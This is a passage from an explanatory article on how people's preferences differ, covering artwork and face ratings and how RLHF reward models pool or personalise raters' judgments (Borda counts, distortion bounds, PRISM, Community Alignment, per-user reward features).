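| Faces (SCUT-FBP5500) | 0.002 | 3% | 0% |
| Photographs (EVA) | −0.006 | 25% | 0% |
| Artworks (LAPIS) | 0.046 | 53% | 9.6% |

The negative loss for the London faces means the constraint improved the predictions. Each person's weights there are estimated from only 82 faces, so pulling them towards the group's weights helps, as a prior would. The other set of face ratings is better evidence against reversal, because each person's weights are estimated from 4,400 faces and are very stable. But it has only 60 raters, all Chinese. If 5% of people had weights opposed to the group's, a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

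### Why 28% and 9.6% are both right

Higashi gives two figures for how many people oppose the group's taste in art, and they count different things.

The first concerns the direction in which people's weights varied most. Higashi found that it accounted for 64% of all the variation between raters. A person's position along it very closely matched their preference for figurative or abstract art. On this direction, 28% of raters had a weight with the opposite sign to the group's.

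The second figure concerns all eight weights together. For 9.6% of raters, the angle between their weight vector and the group's exceeded 90 degrees, making its cosine negative. By the earlier rule for two weight vectors, these raters disagree with the group on more than half of all comparisons if the differences between options point in all directions equally often. Choosing the option that the group's weights rank lower would then match these raters' preferences more often than choosing the one ranked higher.

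The robot users who disliked speed would count towards the first figure but not the second. Their weights were (−2, 2) and the pooled weights were (0.52, 2), so they opposed the group on speed but agreed on clearance, and the angle between the two weight vectors was about 60 degrees.

In the EVA photograph data, 29% of raters were on the opposite side of the main direction from the majority, about the same share as for art, but nobody's weights as a whole opposed the group's. The main direction accounted for only 40% of the variation there, so people could oppose the majority on it and still agree about much else. The 29% disliked the natural landscapes that most people liked, and preferred still lifes and close-ups.

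The direction that Higashi found is closely related to a preference for abstract art but not identical to it. On a subset of 2,345 works, only 17% of the raters gave abstract works higher ratings than figurative ones, so the 28% is not the share who preferred abstract art. The 28% figure also depends on the image-recognition network, ranging from 24% to 30%.

### A continuous spread or two camps?

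The people who oppose the group could be a separate camp or one end of a continuous range. If there are two camps, a designer could serve everybody well by giving each camp its own objective. In a continuous range, any dividing line separates people who want almost the same thing, so an adjustable weight is a better solution.

The artwork raters' weights appear to vary continuously, so partial pooling suits this group. The group's weight on the main direction was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero. A normal distribution centred there has 27% of its area on the other side of zero, so the 28% of raters on that side need not be a separate camp. If the distribution is normal, about half of that 28% are within half a standard deviation of zero and oppose the group only mildly.

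Higashi tested this explanation in two simulations, each with 500 people rating 480 of the real artworks. In one, people's weights varied continuously along the abstract–figurative direction. In the other, 10% of people had the group's preference on that direction reversed.

| | Real raters | Simulated continuous spread | Simulated minority of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from same-sign reweighting | 0.123 | 0.130 | 0.058 |
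| Further gain from allowing reversal | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| The same gain, from the least reversed quarter of raters to the most | 0.009 to 0.035 | 0.013 to 0.047 | no trend |
| Raters who lose more than 0.02 under the sign constraint | 53% | 43% | 10% |

The real raters resemble the simulated continuous spread much more than the simulated minority. In the simulations, comparing the models almost missed the distinct minority because the reweighting model had absorbed it, while the sign check found almost exactly the right share. The sign check is therefore the better test when an analyst suspects a small group with opposite tastes.

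The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Higashi copied the centre and width of the simulated spread from the real raters. The only alternative tested was a minority of 10%. A larger camp, or two overlapping camps, might also have fitted the data. A standard coefficient for detecting two peaks was 0.49, below the usual threshold of 0.555, but two equal groups three standard deviations apart would also score 0.49. The plotted scores have a single peak, which rules out two equal groups that far apart but not groups that overlap more.

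Higashi also warns that the analysis was exploratory. The four models were devised after the first dataset had been analyzed, and the explanation for the artwork results was devised after those results were known.

In an older experiment, people seemed to fall into two groups with opposite tastes. In *Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016), 30 people rated 144 computer-generated patterns. On average, they liked patterns of middling complexity best, as many earlier studies had found. A clustering algorithm then split the participants by their ratings into 20 who preferred simple patterns and 10 who preferred complex ones.

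Averaging people with opposed weights therefore made it look as if everyone liked the middle best. This is the reverse of the earlier problem, in which two people who both liked a middle speed could seem to have opposed weights. It can happen when each person's liking levels off toward the end they prefer. Suppose one person rates simple, medium and complex patterns 7, 6 and 2, and another rates them 2, 6 and 7. The average ratings are 4.5, 6 and 4.5, which peak in the middle although neither person's ratings do.

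The evidence that people have opposite preferences for complexity is convincing, but it doesn't establish that they form two separate groups. The algorithm divides people into however many groups the researchers specify. Güçlütürk and colleagues compared two groups with three to eight and found that two fitted best, but their measure of fit can't be calculated for a single group. If people's taste for complexity varied continuously around zero, the algorithm would still split the range somewhere in the middle, with one group on each side. Comparing the results with simulated raters, as Higashi did, would have been a better test.

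### The same artworks, different raters

The share of people who oppose the group also depends on who is in the group. The LAPIS raters were mostly Europeans recruited from the general public. In *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) had another 129 people rate 2,345 of the same artworks, and each person rated about 230. Higashi describes these people as mainly university students in Japan and China. Hayashi and colleagues report that they recruited most of them through their own institution's mailing list in Japan. The raters were aged 20 to 67, with an average of 29, and about a third were Chinese nationals.

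| | LAPIS raters | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from same-sign reweighting | 0.123 | 0.028 |
| Further gain from allowing reversal | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Average loss from the sign constraint | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| Raters whose weights as a whole oppose the group's | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| Raters who preferred abstract art | 17% | 7% |

The 3.1% is four people. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because the gains stayed large when Higashi reduced the LAPIS data to 129 people with 227 ratings each. The training data don't explain it either. A model trained on the second sample still gained 0.085 from reweighting when it predicted the LAPIS raters, while a model trained on LAPIS gained only 0.043 on the second sample.

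The second sample was also less consistent, with two ratings of the same picture by the same person correlating at 0.59, compared with 0.71 in LAPIS. That difference would lower the correlations by about 9% and blur the fitted weights a little, which is probably far too little to explain a drop of three quarters. Culture, age, recruitment and the rating scale could all have contributed, and two samples aren't enough to separate their effects.

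The 28% describes one group of raters and can't be taken as the share of people in general who oppose the majority's taste in art. No one in these datasets rated both faces and art, so the contrast between the two may arise only because the people who rated the faces were more alike.

Raters in the second sample still disagreed a great deal, though few had opposed weights. Only about a quarter of the variation in their art ratings came from differences between the artworks. The rest came from personal taste, inconsistency, and habits such as scoring harshly.

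The same 129 people also rated pictures of clothes and landscapes, so Higashi could check whether those who opposed the group on art also did so elsewhere. No measure of reversal was significantly correlated between domains. This is a weak test, because very few people in the sample opposed the group on anything, and with 129 raters a true correlation of about 0.1 would usually not reach significance. The features also predicted the ratings of clothes and landscapes poorly.

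People whose weights were close to the group's in one domain still tended to be close in the others, and two people with similar taste in one domain tended to have similar taste in the others. So a developer could use someone's art ratings to find people with similar taste in clothes, but should not assume that a person who rejects the majority's taste in paintings will reject it in everything.

### Can age or gender predict a person's weights?

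Opposed weights mostly didn't follow demographic lines in Higashi's data, so a developer probably couldn't replace 20 ratings with a user's age and gender. The four numbers that describe an artwork rater accounted for more than 80% of the variation in taste for abstract art, 2% of the variation in how interested people said they were in art, and none of the variation in age. Guesses of a rater's gender based on these numbers were right 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.

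For the London faces, raters differed most in how much they favoured male over female faces. Higashi sorted raters into four groups by gender and sexual orientation, and the four numbers predicted a rater's group correctly only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The two largest groups, women attracted to men and men attracted to women, favoured male faces to a similar degree.

Comparing demographic groups can therefore miss people whose preferences oppose the majority's. Awad and colleagues found that average preferences had the same direction in every subgroup of the Moral Machine's visitors. But comparing the artwork raters by age or gender would probably also have shown agreement, because the raters who opposed the majority were scattered across the groups.

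Predicting ratings from demographics is hard too. Hayashi and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash each picture along with a rater's age, gender, nationality, personality scores and other details, and asked them to predict that person's rating. The average correlation with the real ratings was between 0.24 and 0.28. A model given no information about the rater, but trained on other people's ratings, reached 0.42. But the language models were given no example ratings, so they may have judged the pictures poorly, not only the people.

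Demographics do help in some domains. In the EVA photographs, older raters were somewhat more likely to oppose the majority. *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music*, a follow-up to the experiment with computer-generated patterns, sorted more than 300 people by whether they liked or disliked complex songs, and younger people were more likely to like them. Before using demographics, a developer should check, on people left out of the fit, how much they improve on predictions from a handful of each person's own ratings.

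## Language models: one reward model trained on a mixed crowd

Higashi could look for opposed weights because every rating came with a number identifying the rater. Standard training of a language model on human feedback ignores who the raters are and fits one reward model to all their comparisons, as if a single person had made them.

### From two replies to a trained model

A rater reads a prompt, such as "I'm struggling with a loss", and picks the better of two replies. The developer stores the prompt x, the chosen reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻ as a triple, which leaves out the rater's identity before fitting starts. When several people judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice, which also hides how close the vote was.

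The crowd can be small. HH, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 28 of those people made most of the comparisons. The dataset doesn't show who gave which answer.

The reward model is a neural network, usually a language model adapted to output a single number r(x, y) for a reply y to a prompt x. Training minimises

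Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])),

which is the loss from the robot-and-cup example with r in place of the weighted sum. The network can then score replies that no rater has seen.

Next, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. If this stage works perfectly, the probability of each reply ends up proportional to

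π₀(y|x) · exp(t · r(x, y)),

where π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of writing y, and t is larger when the penalty is weaker. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. In theory it leads to the same result, so it treats disagreement in the same way.

### What the reward model learns from people who disagree

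Suppose 60% of users prefer reply a to reply b by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer b by 6. The larger group picks a 88% of the time and the smaller group almost never does. The pooled probability of choosing a is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.53,

so the fit gives a a reward about 0.12 higher than b's. Mean utility points the other way. It favours b by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

The difference arises because the logistic curve is almost flat at large utility gaps. If the smaller group preferred b by 60 units instead of 6, the pooled probability would fall by only 0.001. The figure of 1.2 depends on the assumption that a unit of utility means the same for both groups, which the comparisons can't establish.

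The next stage of training can make the model write a almost every time, even though a wins only 53% of comparisons with b. If the original model writes a and b equally often, the trained model writes a about three times in four at t = 10, and more than 99% of the time at t = 50.

If there are only two replies, the reward model gives the higher score to the one chosen in most comparisons. If there are more, it ranks them by Borda count, which is a reply's average probability of beating the other replies when a random rater compares them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for a reward model that has unlimited data and is free to give each reply any score. Their theorem covers comparisons with hidden context, their term for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

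At the best fit, no small change to a reply's score can improve the likelihood. This happens only when the model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores and the real win rates must put the replies in the same order. Ernst Zermelo had the key equation in 1929, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, although he assumed that a single set of scores is correct. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers who train reward models are therefore using a voting rule even if they mean to stay neutral.

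If each rater answers consistently, a rater who desperately needs a reply adds no more to its Borda count than one who only slightly prefers it to the alternatives, as in the charity's vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps them a little but could keep a poorer student out of college.

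The Borda count can also favour a reply that nobody much wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of users who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
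| Mean utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest mean utility and the highest Borda count. The margin is tiny, but strong optimisation can magnify it.

The winner also depends on which replies the developer shows. In another of their examples, one group gives replies 1, 2 and 3 utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them utilities of 3, 9 and 4. If replies 1 and 2 appear equally often, reply 2 wins as long as reply 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the replies shown, and reply 1 wins above that share. The winner changes even though nobody's preferences do and reply 3 isn't a serious contender.

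To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated how Republicans, Democrats and other Americans value the answer options in 1,519 opinion-survey questions. Changing how often each option appears in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions, about a fifth, and the winner in 136.

Near-copies affect language models much as a second pantry affected the charity's list. A model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways, and each paraphrase enters the comparisons as a separate reply. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others, but someone must first decide when two replies count as similar.

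The Borda theorem also assumes that the reward model can score each reply independently. Real reward models share their parameters across all replies, and this can break even the rule of unanimity. The survey includes a proof that a linear reward model can rank a reply below one that every rater likes less. The same weights score every reply, so the fitted model may rank an undisputed pair wrongly in order to match other comparisons that affect the loss more. The six robot users avoided this problem because each of their comparisons changed only one feature.

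### A split crowd and an indifferent crowd

As with the robot users, an even split can look like indifference. If 500 of 1,000 anonymous raters choose reply a over reply b, they may all be indifferent, or half may prefer a by 2 units and half prefer b by 2. If each rater answers only once, no method can tell these two crowds apart.

If the developer knows which answers came from the same person, a second answer from each rater separates them.

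| | Indifferent crowd | Evenly split crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that favour a | 50% | 50% |
| Raters who give the same answer twice | 50% | 79% |

The same problem prevents a developer from learning which reply has the higher mean utility. The pooled probability of 0.53 could come from the 60–40 crowd, whose mean utility favours b, or from a crowd in which everybody prefers a by 0.12. Shirali and colleagues prove that a developer can't in general recover the ranking by mean utility, even from unlimited anonymous data. Their proof covers any smooth choice model, so replacing logistic with normal noise doesn't help.

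They then show that with rater labels and two answers from each person, a developer can estimate how much utilities vary between people and use this variance to correct DPO. The estimate is 0 for the table's indifferent crowd and 2.3 for the split crowd, where the true variance is 4, so it shows that the split crowd disagrees but understates by how much. The raters don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on pairs of different questions can estimate how often they would give the same answer again. The survey reports the stronger result that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under some conditions on the structure of those preferences.

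Richer data allow an exact solution. Suppose there are five equally large groups, three that prefer a by 2 and two that prefer b by 6, and one person from each group judges every pair. Keep only the unanimous verdicts. The odds that such a verdict favours b are

exp(2 × 6 − 3 × 2) = exp(6),

or about 400 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is 6, and dividing it by the five groups gives 1.2, which is exactly the difference in mean utility. Unfortunately, all five would agree only about once in 600 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every method of this direct kind that finds the right answer must throw away the verdicts with any disagreement. A developer can avoid the waste by fitting a reward function for each group and averaging them.

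In a test on HH prompts, simulated raters wanted long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the average of the three groups on 89.6% of pairs, which shows that pooling can do fairly well even when two of the groups want opposite things. Training on unanimous verdicts raised agreement to 93.9%, a useful gain.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect disagreement without rater labels. Their reward model gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single score. It can learn this distribution from comparisons with other replies, because a mediocre reply beats bad ones and loses to good ones, while a reply that half the raters love and half hate wins about half the time against both.

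They tested this on the HH dataset, where some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. For models trained on only one kind of judgment, differences between the replies explained 89% or 77% of the estimated variation in utility, depending on the kind. For a model trained on both, they explained only 53%, so the method detected the conflict without data on which instructions each rater had followed.

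On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment gave the harmful reply the higher score 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when each reply was scored by the average of its distribution. Using a value near the bottom of the distribution instead cut this to 13%, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

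A wide distribution is a reason to examine a reply more closely, but it doesn't prove that people want opposite things. Raters who find a reply hard to judge and answer at random can also produce one. Shirali and colleagues also prove that standard methods can't reliably recover the variance between people from anonymous data, so detecting disagreement this way depends on assumptions about the distributions' shape.

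### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the highest mean utility any trained model could have achieved by the mean utility of the model that training produces. They call the worst case of this ratio the distortion. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users answer comparisons with consistency β.

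Some loss is unavoidable with anonymous data. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special reply and 0 from all the others. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from any ordinary reply and 0 from the special one. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special reply. Its mean utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others, and a method that must guess among many replies will usually miss it. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater answers once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

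(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5.

Standard training does worse. Its distortion grows at least in proportion to β, roughly twice the unavoidable amount, even without the penalty that keeps the model near its original behaviour. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially.

The following case, based on their proof and again with β = 5, shows how. Most users (97%) give replies a, b and c utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3% want only b and give it 1. Reply c appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as a or b, but the original language model almost never writes it, and the penalty prevents training from changing that, so the choice is between a and b. The reward model has learned about both mainly from their comparisons with c, which they nearly always lose. Reply b wins 3.6% of them, because the 3% prefer it, and a wins 3.2%. Training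 therefore favours b, the minority's choice, over a, even though b's mean utility is 0.03 and a's is 0.19.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this problem. It drops the reward model and treats training as a game between two language models, each trained to write the reply that more people prefer. At equilibrium, the trained model's replies are preferred at least half the time on average over those of any rival that stays equally close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, with or without the penalty. The method can also handle majority cycles by mixing the replies involved.

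These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. The exponential loss also occurs only when raters see replies very different from those the model writes. Developers can reduce that risk by collecting comparisons of the model's own replies, but Gölz and colleagues have not established how large the loss can be then.

### How much do real users disagree?

Two datasets record which rater made each judgment, which lets researchers examine individual preferences more closely. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 English-speaking people from many countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants described themselves and their views in a survey, then rated replies from 21 language models in conversations that often concerned values or controversies. Zhang and colleagues later built Community Alignment, whose raters lived in the United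 States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and chose among four replies at a time.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Shows who gave each answer | no | yes | yes |
| Comparisons by the median rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

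At least ten people judged some of the prompts in Community Alignment, so we can calculate an agreement rate for each of those prompts. We can't do this with PRISM because only one person judged each prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four replies to each. One reply was the default from Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. Two others expressed opposite values, and the fourth was balanced.

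Most of the prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, or concern for security with concern for self-expression. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might get a reply that draws comfort from faith or one that doesn't mention religion. In every country, some participants leaned towards each side of both contrasts. The countries looked much alike, so a separate reward model for each would do little to settle these disagreements.

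However, people's scores had a single peak near the balanced position, and each score rests on very few answers. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned these two contrasts, but the main analysis left out every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time. That leaves roughly three answers per contrast for a typical American. People who chose at random among the other three replies would also produce a peak at the balanced position and a wide spread around it, so the spread is weak evidence of opposed preferences. A better test would be whether a person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the rest.

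The survey's evidence about language models is stronger. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. This matters for training because raters can't reveal a preference for something they never see. When a model wrote four replies to the same prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked it for four replies with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

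They then tested whether training could teach a model a rater's preference for traditional replies, using GPT-4o (a language model from OpenAI) to simulate the rater. A small Llama model trained with DPO on ordinary samples beat its original version 49% of the time when judged by the same preference, so it had learned nothing. The figure was 56% with PRISM's replies, which came from 21 models, and 81% with deliberately varied replies. The simulated rater's preference stayed the same throughout, so only the choice of replies can explain the difference. High agreement in an ordinary dataset may therefore mean that the replies were too similar for raters to disagree about.

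In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on PRISM and on Community Alignment, then measured how strongly it favoured the replies chosen by people with different levels of education. The smallest groups tended to get the weakest fit, which the overall average hid. But each test used only 425 comparisons, so the scores for small groups rest on few answers. The weak fit could also come from those raters answering less consistently, rather than wanting something different.

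### The case for one reward model

Raters agree about a lot. Americans in Zhang and colleagues' survey chose the default reply 61% of the time, when random choice among four would give 25%. The share was lower elsewhere, down to 35% in India. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where raters compared how AI agents had handled private information, two raters of the same pair agreed 78% of the time.

Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise. The ten people mentioned earlier, who compared chatbot replies twice, three days apart, repeated only 68% of their own choices. Two raters would agree on 78% of pairs if everyone wanted the same thing and picked the better reply 87.5% of the time. They would agree just as often if every rater were perfectly consistent but one in eight always wanted the opposite. Noise is a plausible defence, and developers could test it by asking the same people again.

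Pooling also does no harm to the ranking if individual departures from mean utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks replies by mean utility. This assumption reasonably describes many small differences in taste, but it fails when some people love a reply and others hate it, while opinions of the alternatives hardly vary.

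A developer may also want some rules to hold whatever an individual user prefers. Shirali and colleagues give truth and safety as examples. Wanting to hear that a false rumour is true doesn't entitle a user to a model that confirms it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could also be dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that combining everyone's judgments can be useful when a system must choose one action.

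I find the argument for common rules persuasive, but it supports deciding openly which rules apply to everyone, and a pooled fit doesn't do that. It treats a majority's taste for medium-length summaries the same as a majority's objection to helping with a crime, and it would reward flattery if most raters liked it.

Even a developer who wants a single objective still needs the raters' identities to estimate mean utility, to distinguish noisy answers from opposing preferences, and to find out which raters the objective serves badly. Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can match the overall choice rate while getting every group backwards. In their example, two equally large groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and the model predicts 20% and 80%, so the actual and predicted overall rates are both 50%. To catch such an error, a developer must also know which group each rater belongs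 to.

A single reward model can also satisfy people with opposed preferences when the prompt reveals what they want, because the model scores each reply together with the prompt. If someone mentions praying for a friend who has died, the model can score a reply that draws on faith above a secular one. If someone says they aren't religious, it can score the secular reply higher. The prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" doesn't show which reply the person would prefer. In that case, a developer could add a third reply that asks what kind of support would help, and let raters from both groups compare it with the other two.

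## Language models: a separate reward function for each user

An ordinary reward model gives a reply the same score for everyone who types the same prompt. The scores could differ if the user were an input too. Training a separate reward model for each person would achieve this, but each model can require thousands of comparisons, and most people will give only a handful. Since 2024, researchers have therefore used everyone's comparisons together to learn which properties of a reply to measure, and each person's own comparisons only to set a short list of weights on those properties.

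### Shared features, personal weights

For user u, the reward of reply y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y).

Each user's reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the robot-and-cup example, but the features are learned rather than picked by hand. A neural network, φ, turns a prompt and a reply into a short list of numbers, the features. Training fits φ and the weight vectors together to make everybody's answers as probable as possible, so each answer must be labeled with the rater who gave it.

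When a new user arrives, φ stays fixed and only the weights remain to be fitted. Suppose φ has two features, how religious a reply is and how much practical detail it gives. (Learned features come without names, so this is a simplification.) Omar, a new user, makes three comparisons:

- He prefers a secular reply to an equally detailed one that is two units more religious, so d = (−2, 0).
- He prefers a reply with one unit less religion and one unit more detail, so d = (−1, 1).
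- He accepts one extra unit of religion to get two more units of detail, so d = (1, 2).

The same logistic regression as before, with λ = 1, gives Omar weights of about (−0.5, 0.8). If two replies are equally detailed and one unit apart in religion, the model now gives Omar a 38% chance of picking the more religious one, and gives a user whose weight on religion is +2 an 88% chance. Because the reward depends on the user as well as the reply, it can rank the same two replies in opposite orders for two people, which no function of the reply alone can do.

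When features are learned, it is harder to tell from the weights which users have opposed preferences. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can mix the features together and adjust everybody's weights to compensate without changing any prediction. For example, the two kinds of robot user have weights (2, 2) and (−2, 2) on speed and clearance. If training had instead produced the features (speed + clearance)/√2 and (clearance − speed)/√2, their weights would be (2.8, 0) and (0, 2.8). Neither user would have a negative weight, but they would still disagree about exactly the same motions. With learned features, an analyst should therefore compare the model's predictions for two people on real pairs of replies and ignore the signs of individual weights.

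### Four ways to describe a user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of inferring a hidden description of each user. An encoder network takes a few of a user's answers and produces a distribution over a short vector z. A second network takes z and a reply and outputs the reward. The reward needn't be a weighted sum, because z can interact with the reply in any way the second network has learned. Nothing has to be fitted for a new user, since the encoder just processes their answers. Higashi's study of faces and artworks used a similar encoder.

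Three groups then arrived at the weighted sum independently in 2025. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model that describes each reply with 4,096 numbers, and learns a linear map from those numbers to a few basis scores. Each user has the same total influence on the fit, however many answers they gave. A user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the model needs opposite basis scores to represent people with opposite tastes. The same-sign model of artwork ratings could hide reversals in the same way.

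Shenfeld and colleagues allow positive and negative weights and penalize large ones. Fitting features and weights together has many local optima, so they start from a rough solution. To get it, they arrange the answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies, then find the few patterns that best reproduce the table. This requires several people to judge the same pair. PRISM lacks this overlap, so they filled the gaps with answers from a language model simulating the users. They choose each question for a new user to reduce uncertainty about that user's weights. In their tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

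In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train the whole language model to produce the features. They also tried training an ordinary pooled reward model and refitting only its last layer to each new user. With ten answers per user, this did no better than the pooled model. They suggest that features learned without rater labels miss what people disagree about. That is plausible, because pooled training does little to preserve a feature on which people's weights cancel out. But the refitting may also have failed because a last layer has far more weights than ten answers can determine, and Bose and colleagues got good results from a pooled model's 4,096 features after using rater labels to compress them.

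One language model can serve every user. The simplest approach is to have it write several replies and show each user the one their own reward function scores highest. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 replies per prompt, and the advantage over the pooled reward model grew with the number of replies.

### Tests on people left out of training

Bose and colleagues trained their features on some users, fitted weights for others from a few answers each, and then predicted those users' remaining answers.

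| New users | Answers from each | Pooled model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 643 real people rating chatbots (PRISM) | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| 20 real people comparing summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| The same, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The PRISM result is the most impressive because the people were real and gave so few answers. It also shows why methods need separate scores for known and new users. A rival method that gives each user a favourite point predicted 70.8% of new answers from people in its training data, almost the same as the 71.0% for Bose and colleagues' method. For new users, the rival method predicted 59.0%, which is worse than pooling.

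The results on summaries are less encouraging, because the gain over the pooled model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training user supplied 50% more data. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from the pooled model having too little data. The simulated users are the weakest evidence, because each scored replies by a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure the method assumes.

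Shenfeld and colleagues ran most of their tests on simulated users too. In one dataset, a language model simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as liking short or long replies. With fewer than ten answers per new user, personal weights scored 10–15% higher than a pooled model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained separately for each user did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to catch up.

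In another test, 28 volunteers each answered 15 questions and then compared personalised replies with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. They preferred the personalised replies 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). As in the exoskeleton studies, a better default might have won just as often, and the volunteers did not compare their personalised replies with ones tailored to other people.

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The hardest case for a single objective is when likes and dislikes are equally common, because a model fitted to everyone's pooled answers then has almost nothing to learn. A model that gave each user their own weights on at least 32 learned features predicted new users' answers nearly as well in this case as when users mostly agreed. In one comparison with 500 new users,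 it reached about 70% accuracy with ten answers from each.

In Poddar and colleagues' tests, the encoder method's advantage over a pooled model depended heavily on the questions asked. In the first test, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but ranked the middle two differently. The pooled model predicted 95% of all their answers but only 63% on the questions that divided them, while the encoder method predicted every answer correctly. In the second test, one user cared about helpfulness and the other about honesty, and the researchers discarded the pairs on which both agreed. The pooled model then scored 50% and the encoder method 75%. Real users agree about a lot, so the gain on ordinary questions will usually be smaller. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which pooled baselines often matched or beat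 personalised methods.

### How sharing cuts the number of answers

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, worked out the saving exactly for a related model. Every option has d features, and each user has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Everyone measures distance in the same way, using a d × d table of numbers that says how much each feature matters and how the features interact. The table is symmetric, so it contains d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, and each favourite point adds d more. With K users, the number of unknowns per user is

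d + d(d + 1)/(2K).

For 100 features, a single user would have to supply 5,150 measurements. With 100 users, each would supply about 150, and with 1,000 users, about 105. The number of measurements per user drops from order d² to order d, where d is the number of features, provided the number of users grows at least in proportion to d. Canal and colleagues point out that learning the shared metric then doesn't raise the order of measurements each user must supply.

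This count assumes exact measurements of how much closer one option is than another. Canal and colleagues prove that the count scales the same way for ordinary noisy choices, apart from logarithmic factors. The result applies loosely to language models, where φ replaces the distance table. The favourite-point model is close to a weighted sum, because expanding the squared distance leaves a quadratic term that everyone shares and a linear term with personal weights.

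The benefit of sharing was smaller in the real data, in which 48 people compared 37 colours, each described by three features. A shared distance predicted slightly better than separate ones when each person had answered fewer than about 20 questions, and worse after that. With three features, a separate fit has only nine unknowns, so sharing could save few answers. The later advantage of separate distances means that people differed somewhat in how they measured distance, and that enough answers from one person can reveal the difference.

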